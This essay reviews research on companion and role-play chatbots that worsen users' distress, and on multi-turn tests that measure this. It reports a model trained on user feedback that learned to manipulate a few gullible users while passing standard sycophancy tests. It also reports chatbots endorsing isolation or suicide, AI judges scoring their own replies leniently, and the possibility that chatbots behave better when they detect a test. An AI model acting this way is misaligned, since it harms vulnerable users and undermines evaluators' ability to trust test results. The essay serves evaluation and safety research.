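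The model also learned to target particular users. The researchers made only 2% of the users reward harmful replies, and described those users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model encouraged them and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. It often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training did little to stop the behaviour. Filtering out bad conversations helped more but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

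This result fits the prediction that escalation should grow during post-training if the reward causes it. But the researchers scripted the users to approve of bad advice, so the result shows what training would do if such users exist. In practice they may make up less than 2% of users or give fewer ratings. Cheng and colleagues did find that real people trusted a sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again, so a reward for approval or retention would favor sycophancy.

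Chatbots may become sycophantic even when developers don't train them on rewards from users. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that warmth training also made models more sycophantic, although warmth and agreement don't always go together. The training replies were rewritten with instructions to validate the user's feelings and sound like a trusted friend, while keeping every fact unchanged.

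Replika may be an example of what this kind of training produces. Its replies to Juneja and Lomidze's simulated users were mostly curious and caring, with almost no disapproval or disappointment. Yet 56% of its replies were harmful when a user with post-traumatic stress talked about using drugs or alcohol, and 62.5% were harmful when a user with an eating disorder talked about making up for having eaten. The researchers suggest that the constant curiosity serves to keep people talking, but they couldn't test this because they didn't have access to Replika's training.

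Chai's data could help to settle the question, because Irvine and colleagues released anonymised user conversations along with the labels. Anyone could train a reward model on this data and use it to score pairs of replies to angry and despairing messages, with the replies in each pair differing only in whether they agree with the user.  The scores would show whether the model favours agreement.

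## The pressure to stay in character

A chatbot can also worsen a user's distress just by playing its part well. Its replies have to fit both the character card and what the character has already said in the conversation, and either requirement can make a calming reply less likely.

### A jealous boyfriend and a lonely user

A chatbot might play a character called Dorian, whose card describes a devoted boyfriend who is jealous of the user's friends. A user tells him, "Mia hasn't answered me for a week. I don't think anyone wants me around." A calming reply might ask whether Mia is usually slow to answer, or who else the user could call tonight. But a jealous boyfriend is unlikely to encourage her to contact her friends. "She never cared about you. I'm the only one who does" fits the card much better, and it endorses the user's belief that nobody else wants her.

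Now suppose the card describes Dorian as kind and never mentions jealousy. In his third reply he happens to agree that Mia is selfish, and over the next ten he finds more examples. If the user then asks whether she should ring Mia, a "yes" would contradict what he has said about her. Rewriting the card would help with the jealous Dorian but not with this one, because the problem now comes from his earlier replies.

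The card may also lose influence as a chat gets longer. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes earlier research in which models strayed from their instructions within eight rounds, possibly because the growing conversation outweighed the text at the start. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), that research used Llama 2, now an old model, talking to itself. If companion apps behave the same way, a jealous card matters most early in a chat, with the conversation itself mattering more as it grows.

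Chatbots' moods also seem to follow the conversation. *Don't Get Too Excited* (Fazzi, Hinge and colleagues, 2025) had pairs of chatbots talk for 20 rounds, with one told to feel very positive and the other very negative. On a five-step scale, the gap between their moods shrank from 2.0 steps to 0.2 with Llama 3, but only from 1.9 to 1.4 with Mistral, another small model. Chatbots told to be negative were often over two steps more positive than instructed.

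This is some evidence that a gloomy card doesn't guarantee gloomy replies. But the gloomy chatbots were talking to cheerful ones, and a despairing person won't cheer up so easily. The same pull towards a shared mood could make the character despair along with the user. Each pairing of moods also had only ten conversations.

### How developers score a performance

Characters like the jealous Dorian are common. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) collected 5.8 million character descriptions from Character.AI and analysed 1,468 of the most popular. Of these, 18% described an unhealthy attachment, with words such as "jealous" and "obsessive", and 22% described violence or abuse. In a random sample of 1,000 characters, the shares were 9% and 12%. The descriptions show what creators asked for, but not how the characters behave in a chat.

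To make a model better at playing a character, developers often fine-tune it on dialogue in that character's voice. They also need some way to score its fidelity, meaning how closely it sticks to the character. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had a language model find every out-of-character moment in a scene and rate its severity from 1 to 5. The score is

5 − 0.5 × (sum of the ratings) − 0.1 × (the worst rating) + 0.15 × (number of turns the character speaks)

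If the jealous Dorian tells the user to ring Mia, and the judge rates this as a severe lapse, a 5, he loses 2.5 + 0.5 = 3 points for one kind sentence. He would need 20 more flawless turns to earn them back.

Yi and colleagues used the score only to compare models. A developer who used it as a training reward, with no exception for users in distress, would teach the model to keep Dorian jealous however upset the user was.

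### Does role-play training weaken safety?

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, fine-tuned the small model Llama 3 8B separately for each of 95 characters. Its average role-play score, which measures how closely the wording matches reference replies, rose from 19.6 to 27.3, but the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 98.5% to 74.8%.

The drop varied a lot between characters. The version playing Queen Catherine still refused 94% of harmful requests, and the one playing Stephen Hawking refused 88.9%. Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%, and the horror-film killer Freddy Krueger only 23.5%.

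Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning a model on entirely harmless data can also weaken its refusals, so role-play may not explain the whole average drop. The gap between Freddy Krueger and Queen Catherine is harder to explain that way. The size of the drop also depends on the base model. In a smaller test with ten characters, refusals on the same set of requests fell by 22 percentage points for Llama but only 6 for Google's Gemma 2.

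*The Rise of Darkness* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varied the share of villain dialogue in the training data from none to 50%. As the share rose, the model got steadily better at role-play and worse on tests of offensiveness and bias. But the tests are multiple-choice, so a worse score doesn't show that the model would insult anyone.

General-purpose models have almost the opposite problem. Yi and colleagues tested 18 versions of leading models on 800 characters and found that fidelity fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 2.62 for villains. In one scene, Claude Opus 4.1 had two scheming rulers trade insults and threats when they were supposed to manipulate each other. The researchers suspect that safety training discourages deceit more than it discourages aggression. If so, a character card for a subtle manipulator could produce a character who shouts, which is unpleasant but at least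 easy for the user to notice.

None of these studies tested a distressed user. A model can refuse every request for help with a crime and still agree with a user who says nobody likes them. Villains don't necessarily upset people either, since users' moods improved with antagonist characters in the two-week test by Deng and colleagues. The studies show that training a model to stay faithful to a character can undo some of its earlier safety training, and that the amount depends on the character.

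#### Keeping the character and the refusals

Zhao and colleagues also found a way to reduce the damage. Their method gives each training example two scores:

role score = log [P(reply, with the character's profile in the prompt) / P(reply, with no profile)]

unsafe score = log [P(reply, with the profile and unsafe instructions) / P(reply, with no profile)]

Here P is the probability the original model gives to the reply. If the unsafe score is higher, the example seems to contain more bad behaviour than character. The model still trains on it, but with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour on that example.

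Across three sets of harmful requests, Llama refused 95.1% before role-play training, 73.0% after ordinary role-play training and 87.1% after training with this method. Its role-play score was about the same after both kinds of training, so developers can recover nearly two-thirds of the lost refusals without making the character duller, at least in small models. It is unknown whether the method would also reduce endorsement.

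### Drifting without a character card

The card can't be the whole explanation, because models can start to behave like possessive companions without being asked. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studied persona drift, a gradual move away from a model's default behaviour as a helpful assistant. The study used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, which are all openly available.

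They first had each model play 275 roles, including a consultant, a ghost and a jester. Each role had five differently worded instructions and 240 questions, giving 1,200 answers. A second model removed the answers that didn't really play the role. The researchers then averaged the model's activations over the remaining answers. They did the same for answers the model gave as itself, and subtracted:

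Assistant Axis = average activations as the default assistant − average activations across the roles

The result is a direction, like the emotion vectors that Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude. The further a reply's activations lie along it, the more the model is behaving as its usual assistant. Roles such as consultant and reviewer are near the assistant end, and roles such as ghost and bard are at the other. When the researchers looked for the main way the roles differed, they found nearly the same direction in all three models.

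The method builds on a 2025 Anthropic study of "persona vectors", each a direction for a single trait such as sycophancy. Lu and colleagues report that those vectors can detect changes in a model's character after fine-tuning. A developer could use them to check whether training on romantic role-play has made a chatbot more sycophantic.

There is also evidence that storytelling and assistant behaviour work against each other inside a model. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), suppressing a few of the internal features linked to narrative made the assistant interrupt the story to comment on it, or made characters talk like the assistant.

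#### Which conversations cause drift

Lu and colleagues had language models play users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The tested models had no persona instructions. They stayed close to the assistant end when the user wanted help with code or writing, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. All three tested models did this, whichever of three other models played the user.

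The user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the change since the previous reply. The model's position therefore depended more on what the user had just written than on where the model had been before. In one chat, Qwen began as a broker in illegal stock tips and moved back towards the assistant after a series of practical questions. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns.

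This suggests that drift is reversible, which is fairly encouraging. But someone in despair tends to keep writing the kind of messages that cause drift, especially if the replies prompt more of them.

The further a model's first reply drifted from the assistant end, the more often the model answered a harmful question in the next turn (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). The role also mattered, since a model playing a demon gave more harmful answers than one playing an angel at about the same distance from the assistant.

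A character card moves the model away from its default before the user types anything. Many companion characters probably start roughly where these assistants ended up, though Lu and colleagues didn't test a companion app.

#### Qwen and the isolated user

In one conversation, a simulated user told Qwen 3 32B they were afraid to tell anyone about a traumatic experience. Qwen presented itself as someone who would always listen without judging. When the user talked about going off-grid, it replied, "then I will walk with you there". When they said they would never talk to anyone else again, it promised to be with them forever and never ask them to change their decision. It also missed a possible reference to suicide.

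Most of these replies would be in character for the jealous Dorian, but Lu and colleagues attribute them to drift. The replies are quite gentle, even though a promise to stay forever makes the user's isolation worse.

### Limiting the drift

Lu and colleagues then tried to stop the drift with a method they call activation capping. At each of several layers (the successive steps of the model's computation), the software changes the activations h as follows:

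new h = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, h·v is the model's position along it and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. If the model is at 7, the min term is 0 and nothing changes. If it has drifted to 3, the min term is −2, so the software adds 2v to h, which moves the model back to 5.

When the researchers replayed the conversation about isolation with the same user messages, the capped Qwen still offered emotional support but gently suggested connecting with other people. Capping had a similar effect on Llama in a conversation where the uncapped model had encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts. These replays are better evidence than the correlations that drift causes the harm, because the researchers changed the activations directly.

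Capping also reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that try to get them by giving the model a bad persona. It didn't hurt performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. These persona prompts worked at least 65% of the time without capping, so a 60% cut would still leave them working about 26% of the time.

None of the four tests measured role-play, which is what character apps sell. The researchers set the limit close to the assistant's typical position, so a capped model playing a pirate might sound like a customer-service agent. It might not, though, since the capped Qwen still played the stock-tip broker while steering the user towards legal alternatives. But I wouldn't say the method has no downside for companion apps until somebody has measured how well capped models play characters.

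The replays kept the user's messages the same whatever the capped model wrote, so they can't show whether a real person would have felt calmer or left the conversation. Lu and colleagues also note that the models they tested weren't the most advanced available and that simulated users may not behave like real ones.

### A bad mood that feeds on itself

The study of the Assistant Axis suggests that the user's latest message matters most, but another experiment shows how much a model's own earlier replies can matter. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave language models unsolvable number puzzles and repeatedly told them that their answers were wrong. A separate model rated the frustration expressed in each reply from 0 to 10. The rating describes the wording and doesn't imply that the tested model feels anything.

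Google's Gemma 3 27B apologised at first, but by the end of eight-turn conversations, over 70% of its replies scored 5 or more, and some were pages of incoherent capitals. The share of replies scoring that high was below 1% for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families.

The researchers then changed what Gemma saw:

| What Gemma saw | Average frustration | Replies scoring 5 or more by turn five |
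|---|---|---|
| Rejections and its own earlier replies | Rose from 1.5 to 5.5 | About 80% |
| Rejections, with its earlier replies hidden | Rose from 1.7 to 3.4 | About 14% |
| "Continue" or "Okay" instead of rejections | Stayed near 1.7 | Almost none |

Rejection started the frustration, and Gemma's own frustrated replies made it much worse. Having its earlier replies in the conversation did no harm when they contained no frustration. This matches the worry that the kind Dorian's first remark about Mia becomes the basis for his next ten.

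But the experiment concerns a model's own distress when its answers to puzzles were constantly rejected. Users of companion apps often praise the character instead, and Soligo and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone came to share Gemma's mood. It is an inference that a character's bitterness about a user's friend would build up in the same way.

Before post-training, the language models Gemma, Qwen and OLMo showed broadly similar levels of frustration when continuing the same text. Post-training raised Gemma's level and lowered the other two. The conversation history may therefore be dangerous mainly with models whose training has left them prone to expressing a particular mood.

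#### Two hundred and eighty pairs of replies

Telling Gemma to stay calm helped only partly. Adding reassuring messages to three-turn conversations lowered average frustration from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of replies still scored 5 or more. Adding "stay calm" to a character card may therefore not be enough.

Soligo and colleagues kept the calmest of these replies, removed the reassuring messages, and paired each calm reply with a frustrated one to the same puzzle. They trained Gemma to make the calm reply in each pair more likely than the frustrated one. Training on only 280 pairs cut the share of high-frustration replies across all their tests from 35% to 0.3%. Gemma's scores on maths, science and emotional understanding didn't drop. Training on 650 calm replies alone didn't work.

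The new training prevented spirals but couldn't reliably end them. When the researchers started the improved model partway through an extremely frustrated reply, 38% of its continuations still scored 5 or more. If characters behave similarly, it would be much safer to keep one from turning bitter early on than to try to rescue the conversation dozens of turns later. An app could also hide or summarise the worst earlier replies, though users might object if their companion forgot last night's conversation.

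### Fiction or disclosure?

Suppose two users write to Dorian, "You'd all be better off without me." One is writing the sad ending of a love story and wants him to beg her to stay, while the other means it. A chatbot that looks only at the latest message can't tell them apart.

Earlier messages might help show whether a user is still in character. A user who has mentioned a real school or exam, or who stops narrating in the third person, may have stopped pretending. These clues are unreliable, though, because people often put their own lives into fiction.

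Some users also use role-play to deal with real pain. One person quoted by Kieserman and colleagues used chatbots to act out situations that had previously triggered mental health episodes, and called this an important part of their recovery. Teenagers in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) used role-play to express difficult experiences and practise how to respond to them. But some users in that study asked for comfort and got unwanted sexual advances. Knowing whether a scene is fictional is therefore not enough to tell whether it is helping the user.

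A chatbot can also treat an obvious disclosure as part of a scene. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested a "Friend" character with a simulated elderly widow who described preparing to end her life. The character narrated its reaction in the third person, as in a novel, and called her preparations "loving" and "beautiful". In 20 turns it never mentioned a crisis service. The study presents this as an example of a serious failure, so it offers little evidence of how often such replies occur. Still, the character was warm and had no reason to be cruel. Chi and colleagues' friend persona also endorsed more than the default did.

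#### The cost of false alarms

Software that looks for real disclosures will interrupt many people who only want a story. Suppose one dark scene in 100 contains a real disclosure, and a detector catches 90% of these but also wrongly flags 5% of the other scenes. In 10,000 dark scenes, it would catch 90 of the 100 disclosures and flag 495 pieces of fiction, so about 85% of its alarms would be false.

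How much a false alarm matters depends on what the detector does next. A novelist can answer a short question about whether they are all right in a few seconds. Ending the scene is much more disruptive, and users may respond by learning to avoid the detector. Kieserman and colleagues found people on Reddit swapping tips for getting round Character.AI's filters, which sometimes cut off a reply halfway through. Those filters were mostly aimed at sexual content, but someone who wanted to talk about suicide without interruption could look for ways round a detector too.

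### Should the character step aside?

The main argument for breaking character is that a user in danger needs true information, which the character may be unable to give. Dorian can't be with anyone forever or come round to check on them. If his card makes him jealous, he can't easily tell the user to ring Mia. A message that clearly comes from outside the story also shows the user that "please get help" isn't just another line of dialogue.

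There is also a serious argument against breaking character. The user has just told Dorian something they may not have told anybody else, and a standard warning and a phone number suddenly replace his voice. That could feel like rejection, and to someone who already believes that nobody wants them around, it could seem to confirm that belief. They might also keep such thoughts to themselves next time. A 2026 article by Laestadius and Campos-Castillo in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* is titled *Reminders that chatbots are not human can be risky*.

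How abrupt the break feels probably depends on the card. A mentor or a kind friend can ask directly whether the user is safe and suggest talking to somebody without breaking character, but the jealous Dorian would have to contradict himself to do the same.

I think the case for breaking character is stronger when someone may be in danger, since feeling rejected for an evening doesn't stop a user from getting help, while being encouraged to die might. But the risk that the user will feel rejected is a good reason not to break character coldly. A chatbot can drop the fiction and still respond to what the user has just said.

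## Measuring escalation over many turns

A developer needs to know how a chatbot's conversations usually go wrong before deciding when its character should step out of a story. Many safety tests can't show this because they send the chatbot one message and score one reply.

Chatbots tend to do well on such tests. Common Sense Media, an American group that advises parents about technology, found that chatbots often gave scripted, appropriate replies to clear mental-health prompts in brief exchanges. In longer conversations, which are closer to how teenagers use them, performance "degraded dramatically", according to the group's report as quoted in Futurism's *Fundamentally Unsafe*.

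People in trouble often don't send clear prompts. In Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), the head of Mpathic, a company that tests AI models, says that most people reveal risk through subtle behaviour over time. For example, somebody might ask for help planning a 500-calorie-a-day diet, and an agreeable chatbot would help.

The effects of replies also add up. If Dorian, the invented boyfriend, calls the user's friend Mia selfish once, he probably does little harm, but after ten times the user may stop ringing Mia, even though no single remark would look alarming on its own.

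### The parts of a multi-turn test

A multi-turn test uses a whole conversation instead of a single message. One language model plays the user, following written instructions about who the person is and what they want, and talks to the chatbot under test, called the target. Another model, the judge, then scores the target's replies against a rubric, which lists behaviours and describes what low and high scores mean. *MINDEVAL* (2025) tests mental-health support this way, with a simulated patient, a model acting as clinician and a judge.

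To detect escalation, the test must also measure how the scores change from turn to turn. In this invented example, a judge scores three chatbots on each of five turns, from 1 (safe) to 10 (clearly harmful).

| Turn | Bot A | Bot B | Bot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Slope per turn | +1.6 | −1.6 | 0 |

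The slope is that of the straight line that best fits the scores:

slope = sum of (turn − average turn) × (score − average score) / sum of (turn − average turn)²

For Bot A this gives 16 / 10, or 1.6 points per turn.

Bot A would do better than Bot B on a test of first replies, even though A ends up the most harmful and B ends up safe. Their average scores don't distinguish them, but their slopes do. Bot C's slope is zero, which looks harmless, but it scores an 8 in the middle of the conversation, and one reply like that could be enough to hurt someone. A tester therefore needs the highest score as well as the slope, and preferably the whole curve.

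Real chatbots can differ in this way too. Researchers from City University of New York and King's College London tested five on simulated psychosis. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Found to Reinforce Delusions and Encourage Harmful Behavior* (2026) reports that Grok, GPT-4o and Gemini often reinforced delusions, whereas Claude and GPT-5.2 responded more safely. The technology news site 404 Media reports that the safer models grew more cautious as chats got longer.

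### SIM-VAIL: 810 conversations

In *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) used a system called SIM-VAIL to chart such curves for nine chatbots. *Nature Medicine* published a revised version in August 2026 as *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health interactions*.

Each simulated user has one of five vulnerabilities and one of six aims, which makes 30 profiles. The vulnerabilities are depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment (a strong fear of abandonment). The aims include getting the chatbot to confirm a belief, approve something risky or become the user's main emotional support. Each profile was used in three conversations with each of the nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. A conversation ended after ten turns, or earlier if the model playing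 the user marked it complete.

One profile closely resembles the user who failed the exam again. The model playing this user must express hopelessness and push the chatbot to agree that nothing will improve, without stating that goal. No simulated user may ask for self-harm methods, so the test measures what the chatbot will agree with rather than whether it refuses an obviously harmful request.

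The judge scored each reply for concerning behaviour overall and for twelve more specific behaviours. These included reinforcing harmful beliefs, which is close to endorsement, and encouraging harm to others.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest scores for concerning behaviour and Grok 4 the highest. Newer models scored lower than older ones, except for the Grok models. Scores generally rose during conversations, more steeply with manic and psychotic users than with depressed ones. They followed four patterns: staying low, climbing gradually, jumping early and staying high, or rising and then falling.

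When a conversation ended early, Weilnhammer and colleagues filled in the missing turns by repeating its last score. A chatbot that would have recovered by turn ten would therefore look stuck at that score in these curves. After a reviewer pointed this out, they continued the shortened conversations to ten turns. The average score for a whole conversation rose by only 0.23 points, and 83.5% of the conversations stayed in the same group.

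#### Rewriting one message

Scores could rise even if the user and the chatbot weren't influencing each other, because the chatbots might have got worse whatever the user wrote. To test this, the researchers took the first reply in each conversation that scored 7 or more and had at least one turn after it. Of the 810 conversations, 518 had such a reply. Only two of these involved Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the researchers left that model out.

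The researchers rewrote the user's message just before the bad reply, making the user sound a little less certain and more open to help. The chatbots then answered both versions. Their answers to the milder version were much less concerning, so they were responding to what the user had just written.

In the other experiment, the researchers replaced the bad reply itself with a safer one and let the conversation continue. They compared it with a continuation from the original reply:

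| Turns after the replacement | Change in the concern score |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.68 |
| 2 | −0.74 |
| 3 | −0.66 |
| 4 | −0.63 |
| 5 | −0.42 |

These reductions are modest on a ten-point scale, but the researchers changed only one message, and the simulated users had instructions to keep pushing. The experiment is good evidence that a bad reply makes later bad replies more likely, and that correcting one early helps.

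It is less clear how the correction worked. The chatbot may have stayed consistent with the safer reply in the conversation, as Gemma did when its history contained only calm replies of its own, or the user's next message may have been milder. The simulated users pushed slightly less hard after a safer reply, but the researchers consider this result exploratory because a model instructed to push doesn't reliably show how a person would react.

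The University of Oxford, where some of the team work, also warns that SIM-VAIL is a deliberate stress test, so the 518 conversations don't show how often ordinary chats go wrong. Ten turns is short compared with the logs Moore and colleagues studied, in which the 19 harmed users averaged more than 20,000 messages each, counting the chatbots' replies.

### Testing Replika and Character.AI themselves

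SIM-VAIL covers general models, and a companion app can behave quite differently. Juneja and Lomidze tested companion apps directly. Most of these apps don't offer researchers a way to connect to the model, so Juneja and Lomidze wrote software that operated the apps through a web browser, as a person would.

Each simulated user began with 40 exchanges about subjects such as childhood, work and hobbies, because an app may treat a new account differently from an established one. The risky scenarios followed, each lasting up to 15 turns. Before the simulated user sent a message, another model scored how well the message fitted the person and the scene. About a quarter of the messages scored too low and had to be rewritten.

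Juneja and Lomidze then repeated the Replika test on Character.AI, with the same nine simulated users and 25 scenarios, and collected 1,586 exchanges. They chose two fairly neutral characters, a boyfriend and a girlfriend, and avoided characters with names like "Alice the Bully", which might have inflated the results.

| Share of replies that were harmful | Replika | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|
| All replies | 15.2% | 35.7% |
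| Supportive or mirroring replies to a stated plan to do something risky | 71.8% | 60.3% |
| Supportive or mirroring replies to a harmful belief | 13.8% | 34.6% |
| Supportive or mirroring replies to hostile messages | 4.8% | 56.1% |

When a simulated user announced a risky plan and the Character.AI character answered supportively, 60.3% of those supportive answers were harmful. The figure is not the share of all Character.AI replies that were harmful, or the share of its harmful replies that followed a risky plan.

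The paper itself seems to misstate a similar figure for Replika. It reports that 65.8% of the harmful replies came after users stated a risky plan, but its detailed counts imply that 65.8% is the share of such statements that received a harmful reply (127 of 193). Those 127 replies made up only about half of all Replika's harmful replies.

Character.AI responded to angry users much worse than Replika did. Replika refused or set a limit in response to 13 of the 39 hostile messages it received, and gave only one harmful reply. It hardly ever set limits in response to other messages. However, the comparison rests on few hostile messages, and almost all of Replika's came from a single simulated user, the "incel".

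The results for despair suggest that a test limited to explicit talk of suicide can miss harmful replies. Replika gave no harmful replies in the scenario about active suicidal thoughts, where the danger signs are obvious. But in the scenario about withdrawing from other people, 46.9% of its replies were harmful, including "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you."

GPT-5 labelled the replies, and its labels matched a human's for 86.8% of the 250 Replika replies the researchers checked by hand. An error rate of about 13% is high when the harm rate is only 15%. The researchers also report harm by scenario and type of message, not by turn, so these figures can't show whether the apps got worse as conversations went on.

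### Transluce: obvious crises and fictional ones

Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, published the largest of these tests on 31 August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model variants from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and examined 14 behaviours. The simulated users were suicidal, psychotic or manic. The conversations contain over a million messages, or about 20 each, which is roughly the length of SIM-VAIL's.

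Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* reports that newer models were far less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions when users were in obvious crisis. But most models were still too willing to help with farewell notes and suicide-related creative writing when the user's distress should have been apparent.

This weakness is worrying in character chatbots, where a real disclosure can look like fiction. An app built on one of these models could pass a test that uses plainly worded messages and still help a suicidal user write their own death scene.

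Transluce also found that helpful and harmful content increasingly appear in the same reply. For example, a chatbot may urge the user to seek support and then supply a farewell note. A judge that only checks whether the reply mentions a crisis line would pass it, and one that gives a single overall score might give it a middling score. Scoring the advice and the note separately is more informative.

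Recognising distress and acting on it also need separate scores. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports on research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to help. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* describes a study with simulated teenagers in which general chatbots failed to suggest suitable resources in about a quarter of conversations. Companion chatbots did worse than the general ones on that and four other measures, including empathy, which is supposed to be their strength.

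### Controlling the user's side

In a live conversation, the chatbot's replies affect how difficult the rest of the test is. A chatbot that infuriates the user on turn two has to deal with a furious user on turn three, whereas a better chatbot gets an easier conversation. This is realistic, but it makes it hard to tell how much the chatbot and the user each contribute to a rising score.

One solution is to set the user's level of emotion for each turn in advance. The tester might instruct the simulated user to express anger at 3 out of 10 on the first turn, then 4, 5, 6 and 7, whatever the chatbot writes, so that every chatbot faces the same rise. If a chatbot's own anger goes from 1 to 3 while the user's goes from 3 to 7, it has risen by half a point for every point of the user's. This ratio directly measures b in the toy model of mirroring, without the feedback that usually distorts the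 measurement.

But a paced user can't calm down, so this design would miss a chatbot's success at de-escalation. Measuring that requires a simulated user that reacts to the chatbot's replies. A tester can then track the user's wording, or have the simulated user fill in a depression questionnaire before and after the chat, as in EmoAgent. The result depends on how realistically the model playing the user reacts, and a language model may calm down after a well-written paragraph much sooner than someone who has just been humiliated.

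A tester can also simulate a worst-case help-seeker, who dismisses every suggestion and keeps returning to the same conclusion. The exam user might answer "study with a friend" with "I haven't got any", and "talk to your tutor" with "she's given up on me too". SIM-VAIL's users behave somewhat like this. Testers can use them to find out how much pressure it takes before a chatbot agrees that things are hopeless, but most people are less relentless.

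DelusionEval (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) gives a model part of a real conversation from someone who reported psychological harm and examines how the model responds to the next message. The person's messages are more realistic than simulated ones, but another chatbot wrote the earlier replies. The test therefore shows how a model handles a conversation that has already gone wrong, not whether the model would have let it go wrong.

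The number of repeats matters in any test design, because chatbots give different answers to the same message. If a chatbot encourages self-harm in 5% of its conversations with a certain type of user, a tester who runs three conversations has an 86% chance of missing it (0.95³). SIM-VAIL ran each combination of profile and chatbot three times, so its averages across profiles are much more reliable than its score for any one combination.

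### Do simulated users sound like people?

Weilnhammer and colleagues had 27 doctors, mostly in the UK, rate how genuine the simulated users' messages seemed in a sample of 375 exchanges, on a scale from 1 (clearly artificial) to 5 (reads as genuine). The average rating was 4.14. The doctors gave 80% of the messages a 4 or 5, and only 1% a 1.

However, the doctors saw only one message and one reply at a time, and a message can sound natural even when the conversation as a whole does not. Real people change the subject, make jokes, or go silent for a day and come back in a better mood, all of which affect whether a bad mood builds up. A test of escalation therefore needs the simulated user to behave realistically over time, and nobody has checked that with a similar review.

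SIM-VAIL could also underestimate the risk. Its simulated users send at most ten messages and have no history with the chatbot. Someone who has spent six months in love with a character might give way to it far more easily. Weilnhammer and colleagues call their results a "risk floor" for this kind of reason, since a limited simulation is bound to miss some failures. But the term fits only the kinds of failure that exist, not how often they occur, because simulated users who push so hard could make failures look more common than they are.

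### Can an AI judge spot its own mistakes?

The same doctors rated how concerning each reply was. One doctor's scores correlated at 0.49 with the automated judge's, while two doctors' scores correlated at 0.41 with each other. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the judge is at least as reliable as an independent clinician.

The comparison makes the judge look slightly better than it is because the doctors agreed so poorly. If each doctor's score is a shared clinical opinion plus random error, two doctors who correlate at 0.41 would each correlate with the shared opinion at √0.41, or about 0.64. The judge would then correlate with that opinion at 0.49 / 0.64, or about 0.77. That is good enough for comparing chatbots over hundreds of conversations, but not for trusting the score of a particular reply.

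The doctors' knowledge of mental health is also uncertain. Sixteen of the 27 didn't disclose their specialty, and nine of the other 11 were GPs or general doctors. The doctors' instructions listed agreeing with harmful beliefs as an example of a concerning reply, so the doctors and the judge may have agreed partly because they followed similar instructions.

VERA-MH, an automated test of how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide, takes more care over this. Its developers first measured how consistently experienced mental-health clinicians scored the same simulated conversations with a structured rubric. They then compared an AI judge's scores with the clinicians' scores, trying different models as the judge. Starting with the clinicians makes sense because a judge can't match expert opinion if the experts disagree. A rubric with specific questions should also produce less disagreement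 than a slider that runs from "safe" to "harmful".

A judge may miss the same problems as the chatbot it is scoring. A model that has learned to write "she did it to humiliate you" as support may also score that sentence as supportive. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested this by having four models score their own conversations and each other's. On average, a model scored its own behaviour as 0.9 points less concerning than the other three judges did. The gap was 1.76 points for Grok 4, 1.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

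The main judges of whole conversations were not among the nine chatbots, so they weren't scoring their own replies. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, which produced the turn-by-turn scores, was also one of the chatbots and played the users. It was only slightly lenient towards itself, so this probably didn't distort the comparison between chatbots much. A problem that all current models miss would be harder to detect, because swapping judges wouldn't reveal it.

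The turn-by-turn judge also read each exchange without the conversation before it. This keeps one bad reply from affecting the scores of later ones, but it hides harm that comes only from repetition. The tenth dig at Mia would score the same as the first. The judge would barely detect co-rumination, because each question about how awful the exam was is kind on its own.

### The model behind the app

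Most automated tests send messages through a developer interface, which connects software directly to a model. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested all nine chatbots this way. The same model may behave differently in an app, because apps can remember earlier chats and adapt to the user. Memory could help a chatbot detect that someone has been getting worse for weeks, but it could also carry a grievance the chatbot has endorsed into later conversations.

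OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to study how their apps differ from their developer interfaces. OpenAI and Anthropic also analyzed how people use their chatbots for mental-health support, and shared anonymized patterns with Transluce to make the simulated users more realistic. Outside researchers rarely get this kind of help, though it makes Transluce partly dependent on what the companies chose to share. Transluce plans to release its tools publicly by the end of 2026 so others can repeat the work.

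A chatbot might also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. In SIM-VAIL, the judge looked for signs of this, such as a chatbot mentioning role-play or an evaluation, and the researchers found no cases. A chatbot could still suspect a test without saying so. It is less likely to do so when the simulated users sound real, which is another reason to base them on real use.

### The missing tests for anger

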